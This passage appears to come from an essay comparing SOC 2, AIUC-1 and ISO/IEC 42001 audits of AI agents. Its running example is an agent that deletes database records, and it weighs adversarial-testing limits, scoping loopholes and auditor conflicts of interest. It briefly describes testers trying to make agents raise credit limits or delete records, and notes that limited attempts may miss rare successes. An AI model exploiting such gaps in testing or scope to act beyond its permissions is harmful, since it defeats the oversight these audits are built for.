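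If management lists a limit on what an agent can do as a control, a SOC 2 auditor will test it, so Zeltser goes too far in saying that SOC 2's scope doesn't include these risks. But SOC 2 leaves management to choose such a control, while a standard written for agents addresses the risk directly.

Adversarial tests have limits too. If a tester makes 50 attempts to get a credit limit raised and all of them fail, she can be 90 per cent confident that fewer than about 5 per cent of similar attempts would succeed. An attacker who can send 200 emails might still succeed with one, and the estimate doesn't cover new kinds of attack. Fieldguide's statement that certification "validates" that its agents operate safely is therefore stronger than such tests can support.

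Someone still has to compare the database log with the rules and tickets to establish what an agent did last year, because a test of how the agent responds to attacks doesn't show this.

### Who performs the tests?

According to Zeltser, AIUC runs the technical tests itself and repeats them every quarter between annual audits. An AIUC-accredited audit firm collects the other evidence and writes the report. The company seeking the certificate chooses and pays the firm. Schellman was the first firm to be accredited, and Sensiba has since received provisional accreditation.

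A licensed accounting firm has to perform the SOC 2 examination in the combined assurance. A firm that also has AIUC's accreditation could do both audits, so the client wouldn't have to collect the same access lists and change records twice. But AIUC would still be responsible for its own tests. Grace should check which conclusions the accounting firm has signed, since a combined document could easily make her think that the firm's opinion covers the attacks too.

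She should also check the scope. AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", so the company chooses which of its programs to submit, and with which tools and data. Dana's company could certify its customer-service assistant and leave out the agent that deletes records at night. Zeltser recommends identifying the agent, tools, model versions and data flows that the audit covered. Zeltser also suggests asking for the latest quarterly retest results, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit. The safety and society domains deserve a close look too, according to Zeltser, because documents alone can satisfy some of their requirements.

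### Who has an interest in AIUC-1?

AIUC has the largest interest because it writes the requirements, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes possible. Zeltser cites Zack Korman's argument that this creates a conflict of interest at every step, and compares the arrangement to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them.

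AIUC's founders reply that the insurance gives AIUC an incentive to be strict, because it loses money if an agent it certified causes damage. This is a reasonable answer for the agents AIUC insures, and the rating agencies had no comparable stake in the bonds they rated. It is weaker for a company that buys the certificate without the insurance, or for harm the policy doesn't cover. AIUC also collects its fees immediately, while claims may take years to arrive.

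The audit firms also benefit. Schellman calls AIUC-1 "the reference standard for AI agents" and sells audits against it. KPMG had one of its own agents certified and is joining the AIUC-1 Consortium, a group of more than 250 security leaders who help shape the standard. AIUC's co-founder, Rajiv Dattani, said the certification made possible "a broader assurance relationship" with KPMG. KPMG may well have sound technical reasons for choosing AIUC-1, but it also has an interest in endorsing it.

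The AICPA's partnership with AIUC could mean that it thinks SOC 2 alone gives customers too little information about agents. It could also, or instead, mean that the AICPA sees a market, since the accountants it represents would sell the combined assurance. In CPA Canada's *Accountants play a critical role in building trust in AI*, the organization's Melissa Robertson reports growing demand for assurance on AI and predicts that firms now exploring the service will soon be selling it.

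An interested party can still run a good test, and companies pay for their own SOC 2 examinations too. But a SOC 2 auditor works under professional standards that AIUC doesn't control, and other accountants review the audit firm's work. Zeltser notes that AIUC-1 has no outside accreditation body.

### How ISO/IEC 42001 compares

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for AI management systems, meaning the policies, responsibilities and reviews a company uses to run its AI. Accredited certification bodies check companies against it. Sensiba says some of its controls, particularly those on governance and data security, overlap with AIUC-1, so a company that has met one standard has already done some of the work for the other.

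The table compares what each of the three could add to Grace's knowledge of the agent that deletes session records.

| | SOC 2 | AIUC-1 | ISO/IEC 42001 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Subject | A company's controls over the system it describes | The AI agents the company puts forward | The company's way of managing AI |
| Who sets the requirements | AICPA | AIUC | Two international standards bodies, ISO and IEC |
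| Who does the work | A licensed accounting firm | AIUC tests the agent; a firm it accredits audits the rest | An accredited certification body |
| What Grace might learn | Whether the limit on deletions worked during the year, if management listed it as a control | Whether testers could make the agent delete recent records, if they tried | Whether the company has a process for assessing the agent's risks and assigning responsibility for it |

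Of the three, an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is the least informative about any particular deletion, but it could show that someone at the company is responsible for asking what the agent may delete. Zeltser therefore advises buyers to look for ISO/IEC 42001 alongside AIUC-1. Three sets of audits may be expensive for a small software company, though, and a SOC 2 report with a well-tested gateway would probably be enough for Grace's narrow question.

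### How much would points of focus change practice?

The AICPA's 2022 revision is the best precedent because it also changed the points of focus but not the criteria. Accounting and compliance firms gave companies different advice about it. Hicks and Dettloff, in *Impact of AICPA SOC 2 updates*, said companies could continue with their existing controls. EY (2022) encouraged them to consider whether their controls needed to change. TrustNet's *AICPA Updates SOC 2 Guidance* said companies and assessors had to consider every point of focus but could set aside irrelevant ones.

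TrustNet's advice and Wolf & Company's reference to "new control requirements" both overstate the rule, but they may describe what the firms' clients experience. If an auditor works through every point of focus, the company will have to answer a question about each one, regardless of what the AICPA intended.

Guidance can become binding through the questions auditors ask. Suppose the AICPA adopts a point of focus on AI governance and an audit firm adds it to its checklist. The auditor asks Dana who is responsible for the company's agents. Dana has no good answer, so she writes a new control, and next year the auditor tests whether people followed it.

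The effect depends on what Dana writes. Either of these controls could be her answer:

- "Management maintains an AI policy and reviews it every year."
- "Every agent that can alter production data has its own account and a named owner, who reviews its permissions each quarter."

An auditor tests the first by reading the policy and checking the date of its last review. The company would pass even if the agent ran on Ana's login. To test the second, the auditor needs a complete list of agents, their accounts and evidence of the reviews, and would soon find that the agent was using Ana's login. Both companies could say they had addressed AI governance and could receive a clean opinion.

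New points of focus would therefore probably lead more companies to mention AI in their reports, and more auditors to ask about it. They would do less to make the reports comparable, because companies could still address them with controls of very different strength. Many companies would likely choose a written policy, since it takes less work to write and is less likely to fail an audit test.

A binding criterion would have more effect, and it wouldn't need to name AI agents. The AICPA could require a company to identify any software that can take privileged actions without a person approving each one, and to limit what that software can do. This would cover Dana's agent, the script that asks a model for a cut-off and any such software that engineers build later. It would also cover ordinary backup jobs, which would mean some extra work for companies, but those accounts can delete data too.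 A matching description criterion would let Grace see the list of software the company identified. Anyone who prefers this approach can suggest the first criterion to the AICPA until 15 January.
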